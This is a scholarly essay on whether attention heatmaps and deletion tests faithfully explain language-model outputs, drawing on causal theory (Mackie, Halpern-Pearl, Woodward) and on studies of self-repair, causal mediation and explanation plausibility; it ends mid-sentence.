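The output can depend on the hidden state at "waste", and that hidden state can depend on the word "waste", without the output depending on the word. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survives because of ducking, and ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller expects such cases to be normal in neural networks, where many paths connect an early component to a later one. To learn whether a word mattered to the output, researchers therefore have to change the word.

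The simplest test is leave-one-out, which Jain and Wallace compared with attention. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$. The score of word $t$ is

$$\text{leave-one-out}_t = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus \{x_t\})_j,$$

where the backslash means "without".

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, extended the idea to whole sets of words. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer, and both Jain and Wallace helped to build it. For a set of highlighted words $r$, it uses two of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues later compared:

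$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

A high comprehensiveness score is good. A low sufficiency score is also good, because it means the model loses little confidence when it sees only the highlighted words. For a single highlighted word, comprehensiveness is the same as leave-one-out.

A heatmap scores every word but has no cutoff for which words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues therefore tested the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They compared attention with gradients, random scores, and LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs. The table gives the comprehensiveness score and then the sufficiency score for four of the datasets.

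| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129, 0.097 | 0.142, 0.112 | 0.187, 0.093 | 0.058, 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037, 0.122 | 0.059, 0.136 | 0.212, 0.014 | 0.034, 0.122 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036, 0.052 | 0.077, 0.064 | 0.213, −0.079 | 0.029, 0.081 |
| e-SNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.105, 0.583 | 0.180, 0.472 | 0.437, 0.389 | 0.081, 0.487 |

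On film reviews, words with high attention do clearly better than random words on both scores. On FEVER, they do hardly better than random words on either. On e-SNLI, they are slightly more necessary than random words but less sufficient. LIME has the best scores throughout, but it has an advantage because it learns from the model's responses to altered texts, which the benchmark also measures.

A low comprehensiveness score can mean either that the highlighted words had nothing to do with the output or that other words in the text were enough to produce the same output without them. The score alone can't be used to tell these cases apart.

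### When either word is enough

Suppose a classifier gives a review 0.953 if it contains "great" or "superb" or both, and 0.047 otherwise. The review "a great film with a superb cast" gets 0.953. This score is overdetermined, because either word alone is enough to produce it. Deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, and deleting both lowers it to 0.047.

Unlike this classifier, a second one gives 0.953 only if both words are present. The table shows the scores for the same review, and its entries for "great" also apply to "superb".

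| Measure | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of "great" | 0 | 0.905 |
| Comprehensiveness of "great" and "superb" together | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Sufficiency score of "great" alone (low is good) | 0 | 0.905 |
| Shapley value of "great" | 0.453 | 0.453 |

When either word is enough, leave-one-out gives "great" the same score as "film", which the classifier ignores. The sufficiency score distinguishes them, with 0 for "great" alone and 0.905 for "film" alone. The comprehensiveness score for the pair shows that the output needed at least one of the two words, but someone has to think of deleting both to find this.

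The Shapley value averages a word's contribution over every order in which the words could be added to the text. It gives "great" what looks like a fair share of the credit in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which case applies. This matters to anyone who wants to change the output, because it takes one deletion with one classifier and two with the other.

Another test that works here is to delete words in order of importance, as Serrano and Smith did with attention weights. If a ranking puts "great" and "superb" first, the verdict changes after two deletions. A ranking that puts "film" between them does worse because it takes three.

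If a word matters only when it is strictly necessary, then neither "great" nor "superb" mattered, although the verdict depended on nothing else. A defender of this test could reply that removing either word alone would indeed have made no difference. But it does not follow that "great" played no part. A heatmap that left both words unshaded because each had a leave-one-out score of zero would lead readers to that false conclusion.

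### What the theory of causation offers

Lawyers call strict necessity the "but-for" test, under which an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Philosophers have long known that this test fails when an effect has more than one sufficient cause, and they have proposed several replacements.

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. In symbols,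 $A$ is an INUS condition of a result $P$ if, for some $X$ and $Y$,

$$(A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y$$

is necessary and sufficient for $P$, while neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient by itself. Here $A$ is the short circuit, $X$ is the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, and $Y$ covers every other way for the fire to start.

In the classifier that accepts either word, "great" is sufficient alone, so there is no $X$, and $Y$ is the word "superb". Mackie calls such a factor "at least" an INUS condition. If the classifier also checked that no "not" came before the word, "great" would be an INUS condition in the full sense. Either way, "great" passes and "film" fails, as they should in a test of importance.

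However, Mackie does not think that being an INUS condition is enough to make something the cause. When people say that $A$ caused $P$, they often also imply that every sufficient condition that doesn't include $A$ was absent. In this review "superb" was present, so that implication is false. In one of Mackie's examples, lightning and a burning cigarette set a barn alight at the same moment. In another, two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart simultaneously, and people hesitate to say that either bullet caused his death. Mackie thinks the ordinary concept of a cause gives no clear answer here, and that we are free to decide whether to call each bullet a cause. But one bullet *or* the other was necessary, given what else was present, and so was "great or superb" in the review.

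Mackie's account belongs to the tradition that analyzes causes through regular patterns of events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), that tradition lost ground after the philosopher David Lewis proposed an analysis in terms of counterfactuals in 1973. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep counterfactuals but relax the but-for test. An effect may not depend on its cause in the actual situation, they argue, but it does depend on it under certain contingencies. They describe a situation by structural equations, which give the value of each variable in terms of others. For the classifier that accepts either word, let $G$ and $S$ be 1 if "great" and "superb" are present, and let $V$ be 1 if the verdict is positive. Then

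$$V = \max(G, S).$$

If "superb" had been absent, the verdict would have depended on "great", so "great" is a cause. By the same reasoning, "superb" is also a cause.

The difficulty is to decide which contingencies to allow. If any were allowed, almost anything could count as a cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes a stricter rule, under which other variables may only stay at their actual values. On this version, a set of facts is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

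1. The facts and the outcome are both actual.
2. Changing the facts, while holding some set of other variables (possibly none) at their actual values, would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

"Great" alone now fails as a cause, because "superb" can only be held present, which keeps the verdict positive. "Great" and "superb" together are a cause, so each word is *part of a cause*. "Film" is not part of a cause, because adding it to the pair would violate the third condition. When a positive verdict requires both words, each is a cause by itself. Halpern's definition therefore distinguishes the two classifiers, unlike Shapley values, and still gives both words a role, unlike strict necessity.

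This suggests a better requirement for heatmaps, that each highlighted word belong to a set whose removal would change the output, when removing only some of the set would not. The word need not be necessary by itself. This is close to Serrano and Smith's "minimal necessary set", except that a word can qualify by belonging to any such set, however large. The requirement is lenient when evidence is spread thinly. In Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Eight voters would have had to switch sides to change the result, so any eight of the 17 form a cause, and each of the 17 is part of one. Similarly, hundreds of words could qualify in a long review with many mild compliments. A useful explanation would then need to report the size of the smallest set as well as the words in it.

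Whether a word counts as a cause also depends on which variables the equations include. Suppose a network has one internal unit that detects "great" without "superb", another that detects "superb" without "great", and a third that detects both, and it gives a positive verdict if any of them is active. Only the third is active for this review. If we hold the other two at their actual value of 0 and delete "great", the third switches off and the verdict turns negative, so "great" by itself is a cause in this network. Halpern regards this dependence on the chosen variables as a strength, because an analyst who includes the mechanism presumably cares how the outcome came about. But it also means "great" can have different causal roles in two classifiers with identical outputs, so deleting words would not settle which role it has.

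Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of actual causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, including several revisions by Halpern and Pearl, and recommends a different definition. But the choice of definition doesn't affect the simple case of "great" and "superb", since these accounts all give both words some role and "film" none.

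### Components that compensate for one another

The same difficulty arises for the internal parts of large language models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a 2026 paper, argues that pictures of attention weights show only correlations, and that researchers must confirm them by *ablation* (removing a component or replacing its output). Ablation gives better evidence, but researchers who ablate one component at a time can miss a cause if another component can take over its role.

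Mueller distinguishes two ways in which this happens. In *overdetermination*, two neurons both raise a third neuron's activation, but either alone would raise it nearly to its maximum. Ablating just one of them therefore has little effect, and a researcher who tests each in turn may wrongly conclude that neither contributes. In *preemption*, one component produces the effect, and a backup takes over only if the first fails. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later.

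Researchers have found preemption in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. As a result, two measures of importance differed. A component's direct effect is what it contributes to the output itself, and its total effect is how much the output changes when it is ablated. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and a later head adds 1. If the later head adds 3 once the earlier one is ablated, the score falls by only 1 point, so the earlier head has a direct effect of 3 but a total effect of 1.

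*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined individual heads on text from across the models' training data. It found such compensation in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and its amount varied across heads. Ablating a head will therefore often show that the head matters but understate how much.

Both philosophical accounts can handle preemption. Mackie discusses two criminals, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent others if they had not committed the crime. They still caused it, because the replacements never acted. Halpern's definition likewise counts Suzy's throw as a cause by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Researchers can run the same test in a neural network by recording the later head's original output, holding it at that value, and then ablating the earlier head. In the example above, the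 score would fall by the full 3 points.

Overdetermination is harder to detect because removing one component has no visible effect, so researchers don't know which components to ablate together. Testing every combination is impossible in a large model. Mueller recommends searching step by step for sets of components, using more varied inputs, and switching components on where they are normally inactive as well as off where they are active. Switching on would work for the two words, because adding "great" to a review that has neither word raises its score from 0.047 to 0.953, even though removing it from the original review had no effect.

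It is unclear how often overdetermination occurs in large language models. Mueller wrote in July 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated a natural case, though others had shown that it was possible and that redundancy was common. When several components support the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes at least a small difference. In the pairs of neuron groups that Yavuz described in 2026, changing either group was enough to change the model's preference, so they are more like the classifier that needs both words than a case of overdetermination. Mueller still argues that researchers shouldn't accept even a few missed causes, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers using ablations would then consistently miss those kinds.

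### Texts with missing words

Like Carter and colleagues' masking, all these tests of words give the model texts unlike those it was trained on, so its response may reveal little about how it handled the original. The film reviews in ERASER average 774 words, so when DeYoung and colleagues tested whether the top 1% were sufficient, they gave the model about eight words from different parts of a review. If the model's confidence drops sharply, the cause may be that evidence is missing or that the input no longer resembles a review.

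Some of the benchmark's results do look odd. On MultiRC, LIME's sufficiency score is −0.079, which means the model was on average *more* confident with only the highlighted words than with the whole passage. The rest of the passage may have contained evidence for a different answer, or the model may respond unpredictably to fragments.

Similar problems occur inside networks. Mueller repeats an example from the researcher Neel Nanda in which the values of two neurons always lie on a circle. Replacing each value with its average puts the pair at the center of the circle, which no real input does.

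Comparing these scores with random deletion partly answers the objection. Deleting 10% of a review's words at random also makes it unnatural, yet on film reviews the random ranking scored only 0.058 for comprehensiveness, against 0.129 for attention and 0.187 for LIME. Unnatural text alone therefore can't explain the higher scores, unless deleting words like "superb" makes a text much more unnatural than deleting words like "the".

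Another response is to retrain the model on texts with the words already removed, so that it is no longer tested on a kind of text it never saw in training. DeYoung and colleagues mention a method called ROAR, which retrains the model for each proportion of deleted material, but they reuse the existing model. Retraining has the same drawback as the equal-weights baseline, because the new model may learn to rely on words that the original ignored. Its score therefore shows what the remaining text could support rather than which words the original model used.

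Replacing words is often a better test than deleting them. "A recent film with a large cast" contains neither "great" nor "superb", but it is still ordinary English. Mackie's idea of a *causal field* helps explain why replacement is fairer. A question about causes always concerns a certain range of cases, such as this house on different days, and what would happen to a radically different house is irrelevant. If the question is why the model judged this film review positive, the relevant comparisons are other film reviews, not a list of eight scattered words.

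Overdetermination makes this problem harder to avoid. Deleting one word from a 179-word review leaves a nearly normal text, but it can't reveal that word's influence if the remaining words are enough to produce the same output. Finding such influences requires removing many words at once, and the more researchers remove, the less the result resembles the text the model was trained on. Careful replacement reduces this problem, but the choice of replacements affects what is being tested. Using "a dull film with a weak cast" would test something different from using "a recent film with a large cast".

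## Can attention be changed in isolation, as a causal explanation requires?

Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, changed a model's attention weights, left the rest of the model alone, and drew causal conclusions from what happened to the output. In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argue that nobody can draw such conclusions, because researchers can't change attention in isolation, and that attention therefore can't be a causal explanation of a model's output. The argument fails, but one of its conclusions is right for a different reason.

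### What makes a change surgical

Grimsley and colleagues rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a cause is something one could change to change its effect. A causal explanation must answer what Woodward calls a "what-if-things-had-been-different question". To explain the verdict causally, the heatmap that shades "waste" would have to show how the verdict would have differed if the model had attended to something else. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019), which applies Jain and Wallace's tests to medical records, also states the disputed claim in causal terms, as the claim that a model made its predictions because it attended to certain words.

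Changing something is not always a fair test of whether it causes an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. If an experimenter sets the dial by hand to match the air pressure, storms will still follow low readings, although the dial has no effect on the weather. In another example, a useless drug seems to work because being given a pill helps patients recover.

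A surgical intervention rules out both mistakes. To test whether $X$ causes $Y$, Woodward requires an intervention on $X$ to meet four conditions:

1. The intervention alone sets the value of $X$, which no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. The intervention doesn't affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
3. Nothing that affects $Y$ by a route bypassing $X$ also causes the intervention.
4. Other causes of $Y$ keep their values, except those on the route from $X$ to $Y$.

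The drug trial violates the second condition and the barometer experiment violates the third.

### The case against attention

Grimsley and colleagues accept that the 2019 experiments were attempts at this kind of causal reasoning, but they deny that the changes were surgical. Attention receives the results of earlier calculations on the text, so in their view the relevant system is attention and the layers before it. They argue that the experiments held only some of that system's variables fixed. They add that changing the attention weights doesn't produce smooth changes in the output, especially when a model chooses between classes. They conclude that "by definition, attention is not explanation".

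Jain and Wallace's conclusion depended on their results. For diabetic patients, changing the weights did change the output, which supports attention as an explanation. Grimsley and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on experimental results, so it would hold for those patients too. It also weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence, because if attention can't be changed in isolation, shuffling the weights reveals little about causes, whether or not the output changes. Grimsley and colleagues also reject the appeal to intuition, since a rival heatmap that looks strange may still reflect a real causal relationship.

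Grimsley and colleagues present their argument as a stronger version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that detaching the attention weights from a trained model damages the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter were criticizing one experimental design, and they trained a rival model instead. Grimsley and colleagues extend the objection to any causal explanation based on attention.

The two objections are less compatible than this suggests. Training a rival model changes the attention function, but it also changes the embeddings, the encoder and the output layer, which can all affect the output without going through the attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment is therefore much less surgical, by Woodward's conditions, than the one it was meant to improve on.

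### Checking the conditions

In the 2019 models, the output is $\sigma(\sum_t \alpha_t c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the score the output layer gives to the hidden state at position $t$. A researcher can run the encoder, overwrite the weights $\alpha_t$, and then run the output layer.

Overwriting the attention weights meets the first condition, because the new weights no longer depend on the attention function. It meets the second because it changes nothing else directly. It also meets the fourth, because the encoder has finished before attention begins, so the hidden states do not change. Attention's position near the end of the network, which Grimsley and colleagues treat as a difficulty, makes the intervention easier.

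The weights' usual dependence on earlier layers doesn't matter either, because the first condition requires the researcher to cut it, just as a proper test of the barometer requires setting the dial without regard to the air pressure. The researcher can also change the weights alone even though training fitted the layers to one another, just as a mechanic can disconnect one part of an engine to see what it does even though the parts were made to fit.

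Random shuffling meets the third condition, but Jain and Wallace's search for rival weights strictly doesn't. The search uses the hidden states to find weights that preserve the output, and the hidden states also affect the output directly. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting a barometer's dial breaks the condition in the same way. The usual harm is a misleading correlation, but that can't arise here because the hidden states are identical before and after the weights change.

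The complaint about smoothness is mistaken. If a researcher moves an amount $\delta$ of attention from position $j$ to position $i$, the weighted sum changes by exactly

$$\delta\,(c_i - c_j),$$

and the predicted probability changes smoothly with it. Only the final decision jumps, when the probability crosses a cutoff. Woodward's conditions don't require smooth effects anyway, and plenty of ordinary causes have thresholds.

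Grimsley and colleagues also seem to apply a stricter standard than Woodward's. They draw a diagram in which a variable $D$ affects another variable $H$ only through several others. If all of those are held fixed, changing $D$ can't change $H$, so they conclude that a surgical intervention can't explain the relationship. But Woodward's fourth condition lets variables on the route from cause to effect change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a *direct* cause, which makes a difference even with everything in between held fixed, from a *total* cause, which makes a difference overall. In the diagram, $D$ can't be a direct cause of $H$ but can be a total cause. If explanations could cite only direct causes, flipping a switch couldn't explain why a light came on, because the current comes in between.

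There is a real difficulty with changing a *single* weight. The weights must sum to 1, so at least one other weight has to change too. In the review "superb, gripping, if overlong", the model gives "superb" a weight of 0.7 and outputs 0.84. The effect of removing that weight depends on where the attention goes:

| What happens to the 0.7 | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to "gripping" | 1.65 | 0.84 |
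| The other three words share it in proportion to their weights | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| It disappears, so that the weights sum to only 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

"The effect of the weight on 'superb'" therefore has no definite size until someone specifies the alternative. The solution is to treat the whole set of weights as one variable and compare one complete set with another, as Jain and Wallace did.

### What this answers and what it leaves open

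With the hidden states fixed, the formula $\delta(c_i - c_j)$ shows how this output would have changed under any other distribution of attention. This is the direct effect of the weights, and it is the kind of answer Woodward asks for.

A heatmap doesn't contain this answer, because it shows the weights but not the scores. Someone who sees "superb" heavily shaded can't tell that moving its attention to "gripping" would change nothing, while moving it to "overlong" would make the verdict negative. Grimsley and colleagues were therefore right that attention weights *alone* can't serve as a causal explanation. It also needs the scores, which researchers can obtain from the output layer.

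The direct effect also doesn't explain why the model assigned those weights. The weights depend on the attention function and the hidden states. Each hidden state affects the output in two ways, by influencing its own weight and by contributing to the weighted average. Overwriting the weights removes the first effect, so it can't show why the model attended to "superb".

The intervention is also limited in that it always pairs hidden states and a query with weights the model would never give them by itself, because the same hidden states and query always give the same weights. This is the sound part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection.

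Changing only the attention weights can be a legitimate intervention even if they never change alone in practice. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although there may be no physical way to change the moon's pull without also disturbing the tides by some other route. According to the encyclopedia, Woodward thinks it is enough that we can use a well-supported theory to work out what would happen. For a neural network, a researcher can calculate it directly. But the result may reveal little about how the model behaves on ordinary text, where its weights and hidden states always change together.

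### Changing attention inside language models

Direct replies to Grimsley and colleagues seem to be rare. Bastings and Filippova summarized the argument later in 2020 without disputing it. Other researchers have in effect rejected its premise by treating changes inside a network as good causal evidence. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner also start from Woodward's account, and they recommend experiments that make such changes because pictures of attention are weak evidence.

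In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) tested how much of a word's influence passes through attention. Their method comes from the study of treatments with side effects. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the drug may affect their health both directly and through the aspirin, which is called a *mediator*. The researchers treated attention as the mediator in GPT-2, an early large language model.

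One of their sentences begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If the model links "she" to the nurse, "was caring" is a likely continuation, while "was screaming" fits the farmer better. Let $y(w, a)$ be the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring" when the sentence contains the pronoun $w$ and the attention weights come from a run with the pronoun $a$. Changing "she" to "he" then has three effects:

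$$\text{total} = \frac{y(\text{he}, \text{he})}{y(\text{she}, \text{she})} - 1,$$

$$\text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{he}, \text{she})}{y(\text{she}, \text{she})} - 1,$$

$$\text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{she}, \text{he})}{y(\text{she}, \text{she})} - 1.$$

The indirect effect is the part that passes through attention. To measure it, the researchers keep "she" in the sentence but insert the weights the model computed for "he". This partly answers the question that overwriting the weights leaves open, because it traces a change in attention back to a word and forward to the output. The inserted weights are also less artificial than shuffled ones, since the model produced them for a nearly identical sentence.

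In the small version of GPT-2, changing attention in 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as changing it in all of them. The other heads may still have mattered, because many of them reduced the effect, so some of their influence may have canceled out. In an untrained copy of the model, the effect wasn't similarly concentrated in a few heads.

Vig and colleagues also point out that a researcher can run the same sentence through a network repeatedly, changing one thing each time, whereas nobody can observe how the same patient would have responded to a different drug in the same circumstances. Neural networks are therefore among the easiest systems to study with Woodward's account.

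Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, go further and say that in one sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because we can measure and set every number in it exactly. We lack a description that people can understand. Their theory specifies when a simple algorithm counts as an accurate simplification of a network. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. A researcher runs it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copies the part thought to hold the sum of the first two numbers from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should now output 9 + 3 = 12. The share of such swaps in which the network matches the algorithm measures how accurate the simplification is.

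This helps with another argument from Grimsley and colleagues, that causal explanation becomes impossible once a chain has more variables than a person can follow. That problem comes from the limits of human understanding, so it would remain even if every variable could be changed in isolation. A short algorithm that passes these tests would solve it, at least for the behavior the algorithm covers.

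### Blocking attention in recent models

Researchers now often test attention in large models by blocking it. They set selected attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights zero. As *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes, the attention then goes to other positions, so even blocking doesn't change a weight in isolation.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, did this with a model that answers questions about images, to find out why it was less accurate when the question came before the image than after it. At the position where the model produces its answer, they blocked attention in all 36 layers to the question, to the image, or to a random piece of text the same length as the question or image. Before any blocking, accuracy on 250 pairs of yes-or-no questions was 0.576 with the question first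 and 0.588 with it last. The table shows how accuracy changed with each block.

| What the answer position could no longer attend to | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| The question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| The image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text | +0.004 | −0.008 |

The answer position used the question directly when the question came last, but used the image instead when the question came first. Blocking attention to the random text made almost no difference, so the drops aren't just damage from blocking attention in general.

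Despite the zero, the model may still have used the image when the question came last, because the question's tokens can attend to the image before them and carry information from it to the answer. Abhinandan and colleagues make the same point about the question, and say that their test measures only what the answer position reads directly, not everything it has access to. This difference between a direct and a total cause matters much more in a transformer than in the models of 2019, where attention came just before the output.

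Blocking also raises the problem of unnatural combinations. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) adds controls that block other kinds of connections in the same layers, because blocking alters the computation itself. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) makes a gentler change by leaving each token able to attend to itself and to the first token, in the hope that the model will still work fairly normally. The measured effect can still depend on which part of the prompt and which layers researchers choose, as *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) warns, and that study doesn't use its blocking results as primary evidence. A result from one set of layers is causal evidence about those layers, but it may not hold for the rest of the model.

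### Explanations that don't cite causes

Grimsley and colleagues recommend that researchers stop modeling their explanations on causal ones and consider other kinds that philosophers have described. They discuss three in particular:

- *Mathematical explanations* derive a fact from mathematics. Nobody could cross each of the old bridges of Königsberg exactly once in a single walk, and the layout of the bridges, drawn as a graph, shows why.
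- *Structural model explanations* use a scientific or mathematical model to explain the thing it represents, with a justification for relying on the model in that case.
- *Minimal-model explanations* show why the differences between several systems don't matter to the behavior they share. Grimsley and colleagues think this kind may be especially promising for language processing.

They don't develop any of these for attention. They also concede that most theories of explanation need distinct statements or causes that people can grasp, and that opaque networks don't provide them.

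For the models of 2019, a mathematical explanation is easy to construct. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers it averages, so

$$\min_t c_t \;\le\; \sum_t \alpha_t c_t \;\le\; \max_t c_t.$$

If every hidden state in the "waste" review has a score below zero, the weighted sum is negative and the model will call the review negative whatever its attention weights are. This would explain the verdict well. It would also be a minimal-model explanation of why the original heatmap and the alternative heatmaps lead to the same output, because it shows that their differences don't affect it.

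But this explanation shows that attention made no difference to the verdict, so it doesn't support using the heatmap to explain it. It also relies on causal facts about the model, such as that the output layer receives the text only through this average. And it doesn't apply to transformers, where later layers transform each head's average in ways that no simple bound describes. Causal abstraction is probably the closest thing to a structural model explanation of a transformer, since it pairs a simple model with a test that justifies using it. But that test consists of the interventions that Grimsley and colleagues thought impossible.

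Their list also includes psychological theories, which judge an explanation by whether it gives people a sense of understanding. Grimsley and colleagues think this is the standard attention heatmaps meet, and they consider such an explanation dangerous when it looks causal. They call this "causal fake news" and warn that people who rely on it may try to change a decision by changing factors that had no effect on it.

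## Is it worth anything that people find an explanation convincing?

Grimsley and colleagues warn about "causal fake news", while Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that a plausible story can be a legitimate explanation. They disagree largely about what people's approval is evidence of. Approval is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful, but once there is other evidence of faithfulness, people's reactions can show whether a model's reasons are good.

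### Three things called plausibility

Plausibility can mean that an explanation convinces people, that it matches the words they would pick or, for some researchers, that it is easy to understand. Jacovi and Goldberg treat ease of understanding separately and call it readability. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines a plausible explanation as one that is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", which could mean any of the three.

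An explanation can be convincing, be understandable or match the words people would choose, and it can have one of these properties without the others. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis explained in technical terms. A layperson may find it convincing without being able to follow it, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Everyone understands a weather forecast that cites the thunder god's anger, but hardly anyone believes it. People from different backgrounds often disagree about whether a post is hate speech and which words make it so, so a highlight that matches one person's choice of words may not convince someone else.

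Understanding an explanation also means drawing the right conclusion from it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show how this can fail in models that select some words from a text and then classify it from those words alone. The selected words seem to be a faithful explanation by construction, but the selector could pick words near the beginning of a positive review and near the end of a negative one, and the classifier could then tell the reviews apart using only the positions. Readers would still assume that the words had mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a "Trojan explanation".

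To check whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to predict a model's decision from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On news articles with four topics, the classifier was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing. On film reviews it was right 54% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As Jacovi and Goldberg say, this doesn't prove that the models used the positions. The positions might be informative for innocent reasons, perhaps because disappointed reviewers leave their verdict to the end. But the result means that people can misread a highlight even when the model saw only the highlighted words, so researchers who care only about faithfulness still have to find out how people read their explanations.

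### Why a good story might be enough

Mark Riedl bases his case for plausible rationales on how people explain themselves. When someone asks why we did something, we tell a story that justifies it. We can't describe what our neurons were doing, but other people usually accept the story. Riedl and Upol Ehsan applied this idea to a program that played the video game Frogger. They recorded people explaining their own moves as they played, then trained a second program to produce similar remarks about the first program's moves.

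Remarks like these might help people feel comfortable with a program or keep track of what it is doing. If that is the aim, Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that the explanations need testing on people, and shuffling attention weights would be irrelevant.

The comparison with human stories leaves out the commitment people make when they give a reason. Suppose a loan officer says "I refused because the income was too low". If the officer approves the next applicant with the same income, a colleague can ask what the real reason was, and the officer may start deciding by income from then on. When a separate program writes remarks about a model's decisions, those remarks don't constrain the model's later decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg note that training such a program on explanations written by people doesn't guarantee that its output is faithful. They think this matters most when someone relies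 on the output, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that this "may be the worst-case scenario".

### Helpful heatmaps that describe nothing

A natural way to defend a convincing explanation is to show that it helps people do their work better. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show why this isn't evidence of faithfulness. The system draws a heatmap with every output. When the output is correct, it shades random content words, such as nouns and verbs. When the output is wrong, it shades random punctuation marks. (The system is fictional, so they don't say how it would know.)

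Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a person working alone would get 70% right, and the model's heatmaps look sensible exactly when its answers are right. Someone who always follows the model scores 80. Someone who follows it only when the heatmap looks sensible, and otherwise answers alone, gets the same 80 right plus about 14 of the other 20, for a total of 94. The heatmaps add about 14 correct answers even though they are all false, since the model paid no special attention to any of the shaded words.

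The heatmap in this example helps by alerting people to wrong outputs. A warning light that came on whenever the output was wrong would help just as much, without giving anyone false beliefs about the model. Those beliefs do harm when people use the heatmap for something else, such as disputing a decision or rewriting a text to get a different decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's performance nor their opinion of an explanation should count in a test of faithfulness. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. This argument is right about people who only look at the heatmap, but it is too strong if people are allowed to experiment, since anyone can delete a word and run the model again.

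They also object to scoring explanations against words people marked as the right ones, because what led a model to a mistake is often not what a person would have marked.

### What people see in attention heatmaps

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) show how little people's approval can reveal. They used IMDB film reviews and bAbI, a set of simple questions about short passages. For each task, they mixed 100 texts with the model's own attention weights and 100 with randomly shuffled weights, then asked annotators whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction. The table combines their figures.

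| Task and weights | Top three words judged relevant | Output correct |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original weights | 84% | 91% |
| Film reviews, shuffled weights | 12% | 84% |
| Short questions, original weights | 98.5% | 98% |
| Short questions, shuffled weights | 22% | 24% |

Annotators approved of most of the original heatmaps in both tasks. But shuffling the weights ruined the model's answers to the short questions and did little harm to its classifications of the film reviews. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the annotators' judgments. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning when the task involves a second text, such as a question, but not when the model classifies a single text.

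The best-known figure from this study is an agreement score above 0.8, and it is easy to misread. It does not measure agreement between people and the model. It is Cohen's kappa between annotators, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

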